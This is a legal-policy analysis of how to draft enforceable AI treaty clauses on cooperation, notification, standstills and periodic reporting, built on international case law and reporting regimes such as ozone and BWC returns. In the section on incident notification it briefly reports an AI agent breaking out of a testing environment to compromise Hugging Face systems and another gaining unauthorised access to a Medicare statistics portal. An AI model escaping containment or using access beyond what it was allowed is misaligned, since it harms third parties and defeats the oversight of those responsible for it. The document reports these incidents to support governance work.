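Precaution mainly concerns what a government does at home. When a state hosts the training of a potentially dangerous model, other governments also need to hear about it early enough to ask questions and prepare. Framework conventions usually provide for this through a duty to cooperate, but many of these clauses are so general that nobody could prove a breach. International tribunals have been ruling on such duties for almost seventy years, and drafters can use their decisions to judge which wording makes a breach provable.

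### What good faith adds

Article 2 of the UN Charter requires member states to fulfil their Charter obligations in good faith, and Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties extends this to every treaty in force. Good faith means honest and reasonable performance. A state that must consult its neighbours before licensing a project acts in bad faith if it secretly signs the licence first and then consults them only for show.

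Good faith governs how states carry out their other duties and seldom creates a duty of its own. In a 1988 dispute between Nicaragua and Honduras, the ICJ held that good faith is not a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. An article saying only that parties "shall act in good faith in matters of artificial intelligence" would therefore add very little. Bad faith is also hard to prove, because tribunals have to infer a government's intentions from its conduct. For these reasons, a drafter should attach good faith to particular acts.

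### Five acts that other states can check

| Act | What the state must do | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Inform a named recipient of a planned activity by a deadline | No notice on file, or a late one |
| Supply data | Provide the facts that the treaty lists, or answer requests for them | A missing item or an unanswered request |
| Consult | Hear other states' views before it decides | A decision dated before the consultation ended |
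| Negotiate | Meet, consider proposals and be willing to change its position | Refusal to meet, unexplained delay, or rejection of every proposal without reasons |
| Assist | Give agreed help, such as training for inspectors | Non-delivery, if the treaty fixes the amount, the recipient and the date |

Dates and documents are enough to prove most failures to notify, supply data or consult. A failure to negotiate is harder to prove, since a state may negotiate seriously and still refuse to agree. Promises of assistance are usually the vaguest of these commitments, because few governments will commit money in a treaty without knowing who will ask for it.

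### Lac Lanoux: a duty to consult, but no veto

The leading early decision is the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957). The lake lies in the French Pyrenees and drains into the Carol, a river that flows into Spain, where farmers used its water. France wanted to dam the lake, raising its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and send the water north to generate electricity. It first offered to return only as much water as Spanish users needed. In January 1954 it sent Spain plans for a tunnel that would return all the diverted water. Spain insisted that France could not go ahead without its agreement, and two joint commissions failed to settle the dispute.

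An 1866 agreement between France and Spain required prior notice of any works that "might change the course or the volume" of a shared watercourse. It named the official who had to send the notice and the one across the border who had to receive it. France argued that the clause no longer applied, because a scheme that returned all the water would change nothing in Spain. The tribunal rejected this argument about notice, holding that a state planning such works cannot decide for its neighbour whether they affect the neighbour's interests and must therefore provide the information.

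France won on the main issue. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain and take reasonable account of Spanish interests, but did not need Spain's consent. It also gave examples of bad faith in negotiation: breaking off talks without justification, abnormal delays, disregard of agreed procedures, and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals. France had done none of these. The two governments later settled the details in an *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, which required the French electricity company to return as much water as it diverted.

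The distinction between consultation and consent is politically useful for an AI treaty. The United States and China are very unlikely to let other governments veto their companies' models, but they could accept a duty to listen and reply that leaves the final decision with them. The treaty should state expressly that they keep that decision. It can also turn the tribunal's examples of bad faith into rules, such as a deadline for answering a proposal.

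### MOX Plant: an order to exchange information

In October 2001 the United Kingdom authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides (MOX). Ireland began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. According to ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), Ireland complained, among other things, that the United Kingdom had refused to share information and had authorised the plant while a separate dispute over access to information was pending. Ireland asked ITLOS to suspend the authorisation until arbitrators could hear the case.

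The tribunal did not find the situation urgent enough for a suspension. Instead it ordered both countries to cooperate and "enter into consultations forthwith" to exchange further information on the plant's possible effects, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution (ITLOS, 2001). Each government had to report back within two weeks. The plant started up later that month. The arbitrators never decided whether Britain had breached its duty to cooperate, because Ireland withdrew after the EU's court ruled in 2006 that it should not have taken the dispute outside the EU's legal system.

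A general duty to cooperate can therefore support a specific order within weeks. But the order came after Britain had made its decision, and only because the law of the sea convention gives a tribunal power to issue urgent orders. An AI treaty without such a tribunal would have to spell out the required cooperation in the clause itself.

Ireland's separate claim for information shows why the clause should also list what a state must supply. Ireland wanted the commercial figures that Britain had removed from reports on the plant's economic case. It relied on a regional treaty that gave access to information on "the state of the maritime area" and on activities likely to harm it. In 2003 the arbitrators decided two to one that the figures fell outside this definition. A duty to share "safety information" about a frontier model could fail in the same way if the developer classed its training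 computation as commercial data.

### Pulp Mills: a proven breach and a weak remedy

In 1975, Argentina and Uruguay agreed a statute for the river that forms their border. A state planning works that might affect the river had to inform a joint commission, which had 30 days for a preliminary review. If the project might cause significant damage, that state had to notify its neighbour through the commission. The neighbour then had 180 days to respond, and if it objected, the two had another 180 days to negotiate.

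In 2003 and 2005, Uruguay issued initial environmental authorisations for two pulp mills without first giving the commission the information it was owed. It also allowed construction to start before negotiations with Argentina had ended. In April 2010 the ICJ found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached these procedural duties. But it found by eleven votes to three that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duties to prevent pollution and protect the river.

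Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the one mill that was operating. The court refused and held that declaring Uruguay in breach of its procedural obligations was a sufficient remedy. The court had declined in 2006 to halt the mill's construction, and the mill had been running since November 2007.

The case is the best evidence that a court can enforce precise procedural duties, at least by finding a breach. Argentina could prove the breach from dates and letters, whereas its pollution claims depended on years of contested water samples. The ICJ repeated in 2025 that states can be held responsible separately for breaching procedural and substantive duties. Under an AI treaty, a state could likewise be shown to have failed to give notice of a training run even if nobody could prove that the model was dangerous.

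A declaration years later is a weak remedy, however, because it would do nothing about a model that its developer had already trained and copied to thousands of servers. The treaty should therefore specify a standstill, a period in which the activity may not begin, and state clearly when it ends. The ICJ held that Uruguay's duty to refrain from building ended when the time for negotiation ran out, even though the court had not yet given its judgment.

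### Whaling in the Antarctic: a duty to consider advice

The 1946 whaling convention allows a state to permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception for an Antarctic programme that aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year. Australia challenged the programme, and in March 2014 the ICJ held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the exception. The court ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more under that programme.

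Cooperation was only part of the court's reasoning. The International Whaling Commission, the convention's main body, had adopted recommendations asking states to consider research methods that did not kill whales. Such recommendations are not binding, even on states that vote for them. But the court said parties have a duty to cooperate with the commission and its scientific committee, and should therefore give "due regard" to the recommendations. Japan produced little evidence that it had studied such methods, which counted against its claim that the programme's design was reasonable.

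The court also found that Japan had met its duty to submit proposed permits for scientific review. Japan had supplied the information the rule requires, including the research objectives, the number and stock of whales, and the possible effect on conservation. A state can therefore satisfy a notification clause and still run an unlawful programme, so an AI treaty should not rely on notification alone.

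A drafter can make "due regard" easier to check by requiring a written reply. If the treaty's scientific body recommends a further test for a new model, the host state could have 30 days to accept or explain why it will not. The aftermath of the whaling case is less encouraging, because Japan began a new Antarctic whaling programme in 2015 and left the whaling convention in 2019.

### The 2025 climate opinion

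The ICJ gave its fullest account of the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion. It found that customary law requires states to cooperate to protect the environment, whether or not they have joined a climate treaty. In *The "Duty To Cooperate"*, the international lawyer Caroline Foster calls this a "breakthrough moment".

The court classed cooperation as an obligation of conduct, judged by due diligence. States must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. They have some choice of means but may not treat their effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny". To exercise due diligence in preventing harm, they must also adopt laws and administrative procedures and enforce them. They must actively seek the scientific information needed to assess the risk, so a government with the means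 to investigate cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

The climate convention requires parties to "give full consideration" to some needs of developing countries and to "take full account" of others. The court held in its opinion that these phrases leave discretion but still create binding obligations. By contrast, it treated the Paris Agreement's duty to prepare and communicate an emissions target as an obligation of result. It also said that good-faith cooperation would take account of guidance from the conference of the parties. An AI treaty could therefore authorise its own conference to publish guidance on, for example, what a good safety notice contains.

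The court added that due diligence requires a state to notify and consult others when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is needed to decide how to prevent it. That trigger would work poorly for AI, because it lets a state stay silent if it sees no significant risk. In a 2015 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court accepted that Nicaragua's plan to dredge a border river posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua had no duty under general law to notify. A government that hosts an AI developer could sincerely believe a new model was safe and give no notice on the same ground. It is better to use a measurable fact as the trigger, such as planned training computation, and discuss the level of risk afterwards.

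The customary duty the court recognised concerns the environment. States also promised in the UN Charter to cooperate more generally, but no court has derived from that promise a duty to warn others about a new AI model. For now, such a duty has to come from a treaty.

### Article 25 of the Council of Europe convention

Article 25 of the Council of Europe's AI convention has three paragraphs, which differ in force. The first says that parties "shall co-operate in the realisation of the purpose of this Convention". This duty is binding and unqualified, but it names no specific act. The rest of the paragraph only encourages parties to help other states follow the convention and join it.

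The second paragraph has the most content. In the text linked from the Treaty Database, parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" on aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, for better or worse. This includes risks "that have arisen in research contexts and in relation to the private sector". The third paragraph only encourages parties to strengthen cooperation in preventing and reducing risks.

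Under the second paragraph, a state can justify withholding information by saying that an exchange is not appropriate, that the information is not relevant or useful, or that the possible effect is not significant. The words "have arisen" also apply more clearly to a problem that researchers have already found than to a model that a company is still planning. The paragraph sets no deadline or procedure for requests and does not require a state to explain a refusal.

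The duty to share information is binding even though it is qualified by "as appropriate". The convention avoids the wording "as it considers appropriate", which would have left the judgment more clearly to the state concerned. The ICJ's reading of the hedged phrases in the climate convention also suggests that a party would keep some discretion but have to use it in good faith. A party that never shared anything, or refused one government out of spite, would probably be in breach. In an ordinary case, though, another party would have to prove that sharing a particular document was appropriate, often without having seen it.

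Requiring states to give reasons for refusing to cooperate would make a breach easier to show. In 2008 the ICJ heard Djibouti's complaint that France had refused to hand over a judge's file. Their treaty let a state refuse if it considered that compliance would harm its essential interests, but required it to give reasons. The court found France in breach because it had given none, so Djibouti did not have to prove that the refusal itself was wrong.

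The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes Article 25 in stronger terms than its text does, as an obligation on parties to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance". It adds that parties are expected to share the measures they have taken against risks. Neither point appears in the article, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, so a government could not rely on it alone. The article's main strength is that its duty to exchange information covers even research that the convention otherwise exempts, but the duty does not override the exemptions for national security and defence.

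The proposed CIGI framework leaves specific duties to its protocols, so on its own it would be no easier to enforce than Article 25. The MIRI draft has the precision that Article 25 lacks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a technical body before training starts, including the training code and an estimate of the computation. A state that failed to report would clearly be in breach. But few governments would now accept the ban, and many would object to handing over code. A framework convention could require advance reports without including the ban or requiring states to hand over code.

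### One training run under two clauses

Suppose that on 1 March a company tells its national regulator that it will start training a much stronger model on 1 June. The planned computation is well above the treaty's threshold. A vague clause, close to Article 25, might read: "The Parties shall cooperate and shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant information on advanced AI models." A clause with a trigger, a deadline, an addressee and minimum contents could read:

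1. "A Party that learns of a plan to train, in its territory, a model above the threshold in Annex I shall notify the Secretariat within 14 days. The Secretariat shall forward the notice to all Parties within two days."
2. "The notice shall state the developer, the location, the planned start date, the estimated training computation, the expected capabilities, the planned safety tests, and the test results that would halt training."
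3. "Within 21 days of receiving the notice, any Party may ask questions or request consultations. The notifying Party shall reply in writing within 14 days and shall give reasons if it withholds information."
4. "The notifying Party shall prohibit the start of training until 60 days after it has sent a complete notice. Before training starts, it shall send the Secretariat a reasoned decision that answers the other Parties' proposals. The decision does not require their consent."
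5. "Each Party shall by law require developers to report such plans to a national authority at least 90 days before training starts, and shall enforce that law."

The host state would have to send its notice by 15 March. If it sent the notice that day, other governments could ask questions until 7 April and would have replies by 21 April. The standstill would end on 14 May, so the company could still start on 1 June.

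| What happens | Vague clause | Specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| The state tells nobody | Probably no provable breach; it can say that an exchange was not appropriate | Breach from 16 March |
| It sends the notice on 30 April | No breach, since there is no deadline | Breach, 46 days late; training may not start before 29 June |
| It sends a notice without the computation or the planned tests | No breach, since there are no minimum contents | Breach if it does not add them by 15 March; the 60 days do not begin until it does |
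| It answers every question, rejects every proposal and gives serious reasons | No breach | No breach, as in Lac Lanoux |
| It lets training start on 20 April, during consultations | Probably no breach | Breach, much as in Pulp Mills |
| The company hides its plan from the regulator | No breach | No breach if the state has a reporting law and enforces it properly; otherwise breach of paragraph 5 |

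The standstill gives the deadline a practical effect even without a court. A state that sends its notice late delays its own company, so the company will press the government to be on time. A government can still ignore the whole procedure and let training begin. Other parties would then need some way to respond, but they could at least show what the government had done.

Without paragraph 5, only actual knowledge would trigger the duty in paragraph 1, and a government could avoid that duty by never asking developers about their plans. The duty to pass a reporting law is one of result, but the duty to enforce it is one of due diligence, because no regulator can catch every concealed project.

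Sixty days is a compromise. The 180-day periods in the River Uruguay statute would be far too long for an industry that releases several new models a year, while a week would not give a foreign ministry time to consult its experts. Companies will object to any delay. They will also object to disclosing their plans to competitors' governments, so the list of minimum contents leaves out training code, and states could report computation as a range.

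### The case for vague wording

Supporters of a general clause argue that more states will join if cooperation places little burden on them, and that officials who meet regularly will come to trust each other and share more than the treaty requires. A loose duty can also cover problems that nobody foresaw. Hoxtell reports that in a 2021 consultation for the Council of Europe's convention, some respondents, mainly from companies and technical groups, feared that rigid rules would not keep up with the technology. But Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have proved ineffective.

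The cases give this argument some support. The MOX Plant order shows that a tribunal can derive concrete steps from general language, and in the whaling case a duty the convention did not spell out helped defeat an implausible defence. But in both cases a court had jurisdiction. That is not assured under most AI treaty proposals, and the Council of Europe's convention provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose.

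The claim about trust is weaker. France and Spain reached a lasting arrangement at Lac Lanoux after decades of dealing with each other under a clause that required prior notice. Argentina and Uruguay agreed on joint monitoring of the mill within months of the 2010 judgment. These are only two cases, both between neighbours with many other reasons to get along, but precise duties evidently did not prevent cooperation.

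Precise duties may deter some states from joining a treaty. The 1991 Espoo Convention requires states to notify their neighbours of projects likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border. It specifies what the notice must contain and requires states to send it no later than they inform their own public. The convention began as a regional treaty and now has 45 parties, but the United States and Russia signed it and never ratified it. Vague wording has not persuaded the United States to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention so far either.

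An article can include both kinds of clause. It can open with a general duty to cooperate, which would cover unforeseen problems, and continue with the specific duty to give notice of large training runs "as a minimum and without limiting the general duty". If negotiators must make concessions to bring in a reluctant state, they should shorten the standstill or the list of contents before they remove the deadline or add "as appropriate". A 30-day standstill would still set a date by which other governments must be told about the model.

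## Regular reports and exchange of knowledge

Besides notices of single events such as large training runs, governments need regular information on how each party applies the treaty, how much frontier development it hosts and what scientists have learned about the risks. Treaties provide for this through periodic reports due on fixed dates and scientific bodies that work to a set timetable.

An AI treaty would do better to treat separately three kinds of information that drafters sometimes put into one article on "exchange of information". The first is a government's account of its own measures, which covers its laws, regulators and enforcement. The second is technical data, meaning figures such as tonnes of a chemical or, for AI, the number of advanced chips a country has imported. The third is a joint scientific assessment, in which experts from many countries weigh the available evidence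 and say what it supports. A treaty could, for example, treat them as follows.

| Drafting choice | Account of measures | Technical data | Joint scientific assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Laws, regulator, budget, enforcement decisions | A closed list of figures, with units | Questions set by the parties; findings with levels of confidence |
| Format | Short questionnaire with links to the laws | Numerical form with no blank cells | Expert report with a summary for governments |
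| Frequency | Every two years, with updates after major changes | Every six months | Every year, with short updates between |
| Publication | In full | By default, with ranges for sensitive figures | In full, including dissent |
| Who checks | Secretariat for completeness, other parties for substance | Secretariat, against trading partners' and outside figures | Scientists who did not write it |
| Help for small states | Model answers and legal advice | Money for a national data officer | Travel and research funds for their experts |

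Separate timetables for figures and legal texts matter because figures go out of date faster. If one long report contains both, the figures cannot be published until every ministry has approved the text.

### How many states report, and when

| Report | Filed by the deadline | Filed later |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone data for 2024 | 170 of 198 parties (86%) | 197 of 198 by August 2026 |
| First transparency reports under the Paris Agreement | 73 of the 120 parties obliged to file (61%) | 105 parties up to date and 14 not, by July 2026 |
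| Tobacco convention, 2025 cycle | – | 129 of 183 parties (70%) by July 2025 |
| Biological weapons returns, 2025 | 67 of 189 parties (35%) | 108 of 189 by September 2025 |

Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol gives each party nine months after the end of a year to report how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported, exported and destroyed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that every party has reported for every year from 1986 to 2023, and that only Armenia had not yet reported for 2024.

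The biennial transparency reports under the Paris Agreement are much longer. They contain an inventory of greenhouse gases and describe progress towards the national target, and developed countries must also report their support for poorer ones. Moosmann (2025), in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, counted 86 reports by the deadline of 31 December 2024. Thirteen came from the least developed countries and small island states, which may report when they choose. Moosmann suggests that the parties that missed the deadline did so because of limited resources, slow domestic approval and trouble with the electronic forms, which the UN climate secretariat was still changing in December 2024.

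Most of the late reports had arrived by July 2026, according to a notice from the climate secretariat, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The agreement's compliance committee, which cannot punish governments, wrote to those concerned, offered consultations and compiled a guide to sources of help. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. By 20 May, the secretariat had received only emissions inventories, mostly from developed countries, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026).

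Counting the parties that report can mislead, because some matter far more than others. The first hundred or so reports under the Paris Agreement covered about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). Under an AI treaty, two reports from the United States and China would be more useful than 150 punctual reports from countries without frontier developers.

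Many governments also include information in their Paris reports that the agreement does not require. Of the 86 reports that Moosmann examined, 77 had a chapter on climate impacts and adaptation, which the agreement says parties "should" cover, and 50 had a section on loss and damage, which is optional. Of the 68 parties that filed separate progress tables, 64 completed a voluntary one describing their target. Governments evidently fill in a form when they are given one, and many willingly describe needs for which they want help. The compulsory part of an AI report should therefore focus on information that governments would prefer to omit.

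The older national communications under the 1992 climate convention had a looser timetable. Developing countries had three years to submit their first, but the three years could start when funding arrived, and the least developed countries could choose their own date. China submitted its first in 2004, ten years after the convention entered into force, and its second in 2012. It is fair to let a poor country wait for funding before it reports, but an AI treaty should not give the same leeway to a state that hosts frontier developers.

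According to *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (WHO FCTC Secretariat, 2025), the tobacco convention's secretariat introduced a new questionnaire and online platform in the same reporting cycle. Most of the indicators changed, so in many cases the secretariat needed new baselines, and it filled gaps with data that the WHO had collected for other purposes. An AI questionnaire will also need frequent revision, but a small core of unchanged questions would keep answers comparable across years.

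### Why ozone data came in and weapons returns often did not

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have exchanged annual returns, known as confidence-building measures, since 1987. Six forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The number of returns rose from 30 in 1987 to 71 in 2010 (Trapp, 2011, *Review ... and what next?*), then to 106 for 2023 and 113 for 2024 (CBW Events, 2025). The 2024 total was a record, but more than a third of the parties still submitted no return.

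The legal basis for these returns is weaker than for ozone reporting. The convention's text does not require them. A review conference agreed on them in 1986, and later conferences have only urged parties to send them. The ozone protocol itself requires parties to report data, and the meeting of the parties names those that don't. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*, the 2025 meeting listed Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe as in non-compliance until their data arrived. All but Armenia had reported by the following August.

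The ozone secretariat also uses the figures to compare each country's consumption with its legal limit, and the fund that helps developing countries phase out the chemicals can plan better if the data come early. Weapons returns have no such limit to be compared with. The head of the convention's support unit told delegates at a briefing in August 2025 that the returns were not designed for assessing compliance, according to a UN transcript. The unit had surveyed about sixty officials, most of whom prepare returns themselves. Only 7 per cent regularly read other countries' returns, and 59 per cent never or hardly ever did. CBW Events suggests that uncertainty about what the returns achieve may discourage states from sending them.

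Ozone data are also easier to collect. Customs officers and licensing authorities routinely record most of the trade, and since the early 1990s the fund has paid for ozone offices in developing countries. An official preparing a weapons return has to ask other ministries about laboratories and defence research, often without any legal power to demand an answer. In the same survey, 42 per cent had done the job for only one or two years. Biodefence is also a military secret in many countries, whereas governments have much less reason to hide refrigerant imports.

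With so many differences at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. The weapons returns offer some evidence on whether practical help increases reporting, because participation has grown while their legal status has stayed the same. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of returns submitted on time rose from 39 to 67, and the number of parties that had never sent one fell from 62 to 35. From 2022 the support unit ran 55 training events, and in 2024 it opened a better online platform. Training probably accounts for some of the improvement but not all, since CBW Events dates the steady rise from 2017. The unit did this with very few people, as a review conference had only recently raised its staff from three to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

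The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2023) describes a step-by-step approach for newcomers, in which a state submits one form in its first year, such as the summary of its laws, and adds others later. An AI treaty could adopt this approach for countries with little to report, as long as it sets a date for the full report.

### Complete returns can still be wrong

A high submission rate is weak evidence that the reports are accurate. In 2006 the European Union complained that states often completed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forms inconsistently or left parts out. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a later study based on 53 expert interviews, found that restricted access, a lack of analysis and doubts about completeness still limited the forms' value. In 2025 about 65 per cent of states allowed only other parties to the convention to read their forms, so independent researchers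 could not make up for governments' lack of interest.

Ozone data also have problems. Eritrea first reported that its 2024 consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants, was 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent above its limit of 169,249 tonnes. It later corrected the figure to 4 tonnes below the limit. The correction may be honest, but an outsider cannot tell from the reporting form alone.

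Trading partners' records and measurements of the air both help to check what countries report. The ozone secretariat collects the destinations of exports and sends each importing country the totals that others say they shipped to it. For 2024, exporters named the destination of 99 per cent of their shipments by weight, while importers named the source of only 72 per cent. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although governments had reported almost no production for years, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The American environmental group NRDC described a similar gap in 2024 between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amount in the atmosphere.

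The closest equivalents in AI to the traces that pollutants leave in the atmosphere are chip shipments, electricity use and large data centers. The reporting form should cover these even if the parties care more about the models, because other countries can compare the answers with their own evidence.

### Exchanging knowledge through a scientific panel

Under the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, parties were to exchange scientific, technical, commercial and legal information, and to decide later how and when to report on their measures. Article 9 of the Montreal Protocol then required each party to submit a summary every two years of its research, public awareness work and exchange of information. Almost no parties do so, and the only new summary in the secretariat's 2026 report came from Lithuania and covered 2020 and 2021. At a recent committee meeting, the Ozone Secretariat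 said that parties regard their contributions to the protocol's assessment panels as sufficient. The committee had informally accepted much the same view in 2002.

The parties had good reason to prefer the panels. Since 1990 the protocol has required the parties to review its controls at least every four years, using expert assessments of the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of substitutes. Negotiators use those assessments when they decide whether to tighten the limits. One joint report before a scheduled decision was more useful than nearly two hundred national reports. For AI, a duty to take part in a joint assessment would probably achieve more than a general duty to write about research.

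### Article 24 of the Council of Europe convention

Article 24 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The report must explain what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. If the convention enters into force on 1 April 2027, its first parties will have until 1 April 2029 to report.

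The reference to private companies is the article's most useful feature. Once Ukraine becomes a party, for example, it will have to explain what its "other appropriate measures" are. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who reported on the draft convention for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, expected the reporting duty and peer pressure to "foster advances over time".

Peer pressure requires reports that others can read and compare, and the article guarantees neither. It leaves the format and process to the conference of the parties. It does not itself set how often parties must report after the first time, require publication or name a reviewer. It also does not require technical data, so a party could comply without saying how many frontier models its companies had trained. The conference can fix much of this without an amendment by adopting a two-year cycle, a common questionnaire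 and a rule that reports are public. For questions on risk assessment, it could draw on HUDERIA, a framework that the convention's drafting committee published in November 2024, according to Hoxtell.

### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

Companies hold most of the information that governments lack, and some already publish part of it. In 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. The OECD opened a reporting system for the code in February 2025 and published the first reports that April. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but no major Chinese developer did.

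The questionnaire covers how a developer identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, governs itself, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, and invests in safety research and the public benefit. Developers answer in their own words, and no outside body verifies the answers. The reports are useful for learning how companies describe their methods but are a poor basis for comparing companies, because two developers can report "rigorous testing" after very different amounts of work.

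A treaty could build on this system with little extra effort. Parties could require every developer above the compute threshold to complete the questionnaire each year and add a few figures, such as the number of safety staff and the number of days of testing before each release. National regulators would collect the answers and could penalise false ones under domestic law, which the OECD cannot do.

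### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments can also produce technical knowledge together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which drops the word "safety" and fits its emphasis on testing methods. China was not a founding member, but the World Internet Conference framework, which has many Chinese contributors, cites the network's joint testing as one of the global efforts on AI governance.

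In the network's first exercise, several institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and compared their scores. Small differences in method and in how they ran the model changed the results. If a treaty requires states to report test results without prescribing the test, the results will therefore not be comparable. Later rounds added more languages and, by mid-2025, AI agents that use software tools.

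The network is not based on a treaty, so a government can leave or stop contributing at any time. A framework convention could give it a modest permanent task, such as maintaining the standard tests named in an annex and running a joint exercise each year on at least one newly released model. Released models are the easiest place to start because developers don't have to disclose confidential information. Institutes from countries outside the network, including China, should be able to take part on equal terms.

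### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's task is to assess existing research and produce one summary report a year that informs policy without prescribing it. Its first output was the preliminary report of July 2026.

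That timetable is much faster than in climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes five to eight years over each full assessment, and governments approve its summary line by line. This makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later, but AI changes too quickly for such a slow process. An annual report whose content is decided by experts alone is better for AI, even if some governments find it easier to ignore.

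The panel's main weakness is its limited access to evidence. It works from existing research, and much of what matters about frontier models is never made public. Unlike the ozone panels, it also has no treaty body to act on its conclusions. A framework convention could address both problems in two sentences: "The Secretariat shall give the Panel the data that Parties report under this Convention, subject to the rules on confidentiality. The Conference of the Parties shall consider each annual report of the Panel at its next meeting and shall decide whether to revise Annex I." Using the existing panel would be quicker and cheaper than creating a rival, though American opposition to the panel might be another obstacle to American membership of the treaty.

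### A one-page report for frontier AI

The following clause would set up the technical report: "Each Party shall submit the form in Annex II by 31 March and 30 September each year, covering the half-year that ended three months earlier, and shall enter zero where it has nothing to report. The Secretariat shall publish the forms within 14 days, name late Parties, and send each Party the figures other Parties reported about trade with it."

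The instruction to enter zero is based on experience with ozone reporting, where eight parties left cells blank in their forms for 2024 and the blanks had to be clarified or replaced. The instruction also keeps reporting simple for a country without frontier developers, which would enter zero in several rows.

Here is the form as an imaginary country, State A, might complete it for January to June 2028. It adds a few lines on laws and enforcement so that readers don't have to wait two years for the longer account of measures.

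| Item | State A's entry | Checkable from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on frontier AI in force | One act, amended in March; link given | Yes, from the published text |
| Regulator's technical staff and annual budget | 46 people; 19 million euros | Yes, from budget and audit documents |
| Models above the threshold released | 3 | Mostly; releases are public, but their training computation may not be |
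| Models above the threshold trained but not released | 2 | No |
| Training computation of each model, by range | Four between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations; one above 10²⁶ | Partly; outside estimates can be far off |
| Data centres above 100 megawatts | 4 sites, 1,150 megawatts in total | Mostly; satellite images and grid permits show size but not use |
| Advanced AI chips imported, by country of origin | 120,000 from State B | Yes, against State B's export figure |
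| Released models that an independent body tested first | 2 of 3; reports linked | Yes; the testers can confirm it |
| Orders, fines and refusals | One release delayed by 30 days | Yes, if the regulator publishes its decisions |
| Urgent incident notices sent | 1 | Partly; the secretariat has the notices but cannot see unreported incidents |

Suppose State B reports that it exported 150,000 chips to State A in the same period. The gap of 30,000 is a fifth of the shipments. Some chips may have been in transit at the end of June, State A may have re-exported some, the two customs services may count differently, or smugglers may have diverted some. The secretariat would send both governments the figures and ask for an explanation. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 30,000 chips need about 42 megawatts. A single site of that size would be hard to conceal,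 but it would fall below the form's 100-megawatt threshold, and the chips could be spread over many smaller buildings.

The row on unreleased models is the most important for safety and the hardest to check. State A knows the number only if its developers tell the truth. The treaty can make honest reporting more likely by requiring each developer's chief executive to sign the figure, making false statements an offence under national law and protecting employees who report them. Other parties would still rely on State A to investigate its own companies, so they should treat the figure as an unverified declaration and give more weight to the rows they can compare with their own evidence.

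## Notifying other states of AI incidents

Half-yearly reports arrive too late to help in an emergency. Treaties on dangerous activities therefore often add a duty of incident notification, which requires states to promptly tell other states or an international body when a specified harmful or dangerous event occurs. AI has already caused such events. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that one OpenAI agent broke out of a controlled testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that another gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. No AI treaty required the United States to notify Australia of the unauthorised access.

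### The parts of the clause

A notification clause must specify which events trigger it, who decides that one has occurred, the deadline, the recipient, the minimum contents, the follow-up, and the protections for a state that reports. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the International Health Regulations of 2005 differ greatly on these points.

| Part | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
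|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | Two "yes" answers to four questions, or any case of four listed diseases |
| Who decides | The state where the accident happens | The state where the event happens, but the WHO can ask it to verify outside reports |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
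| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The WHO |
| Contents | Time, place and nature at once; cause, size of release, weather and protective measures promptly afterwards | Laboratory results, cases, deaths, conditions affecting spread, and measures taken |
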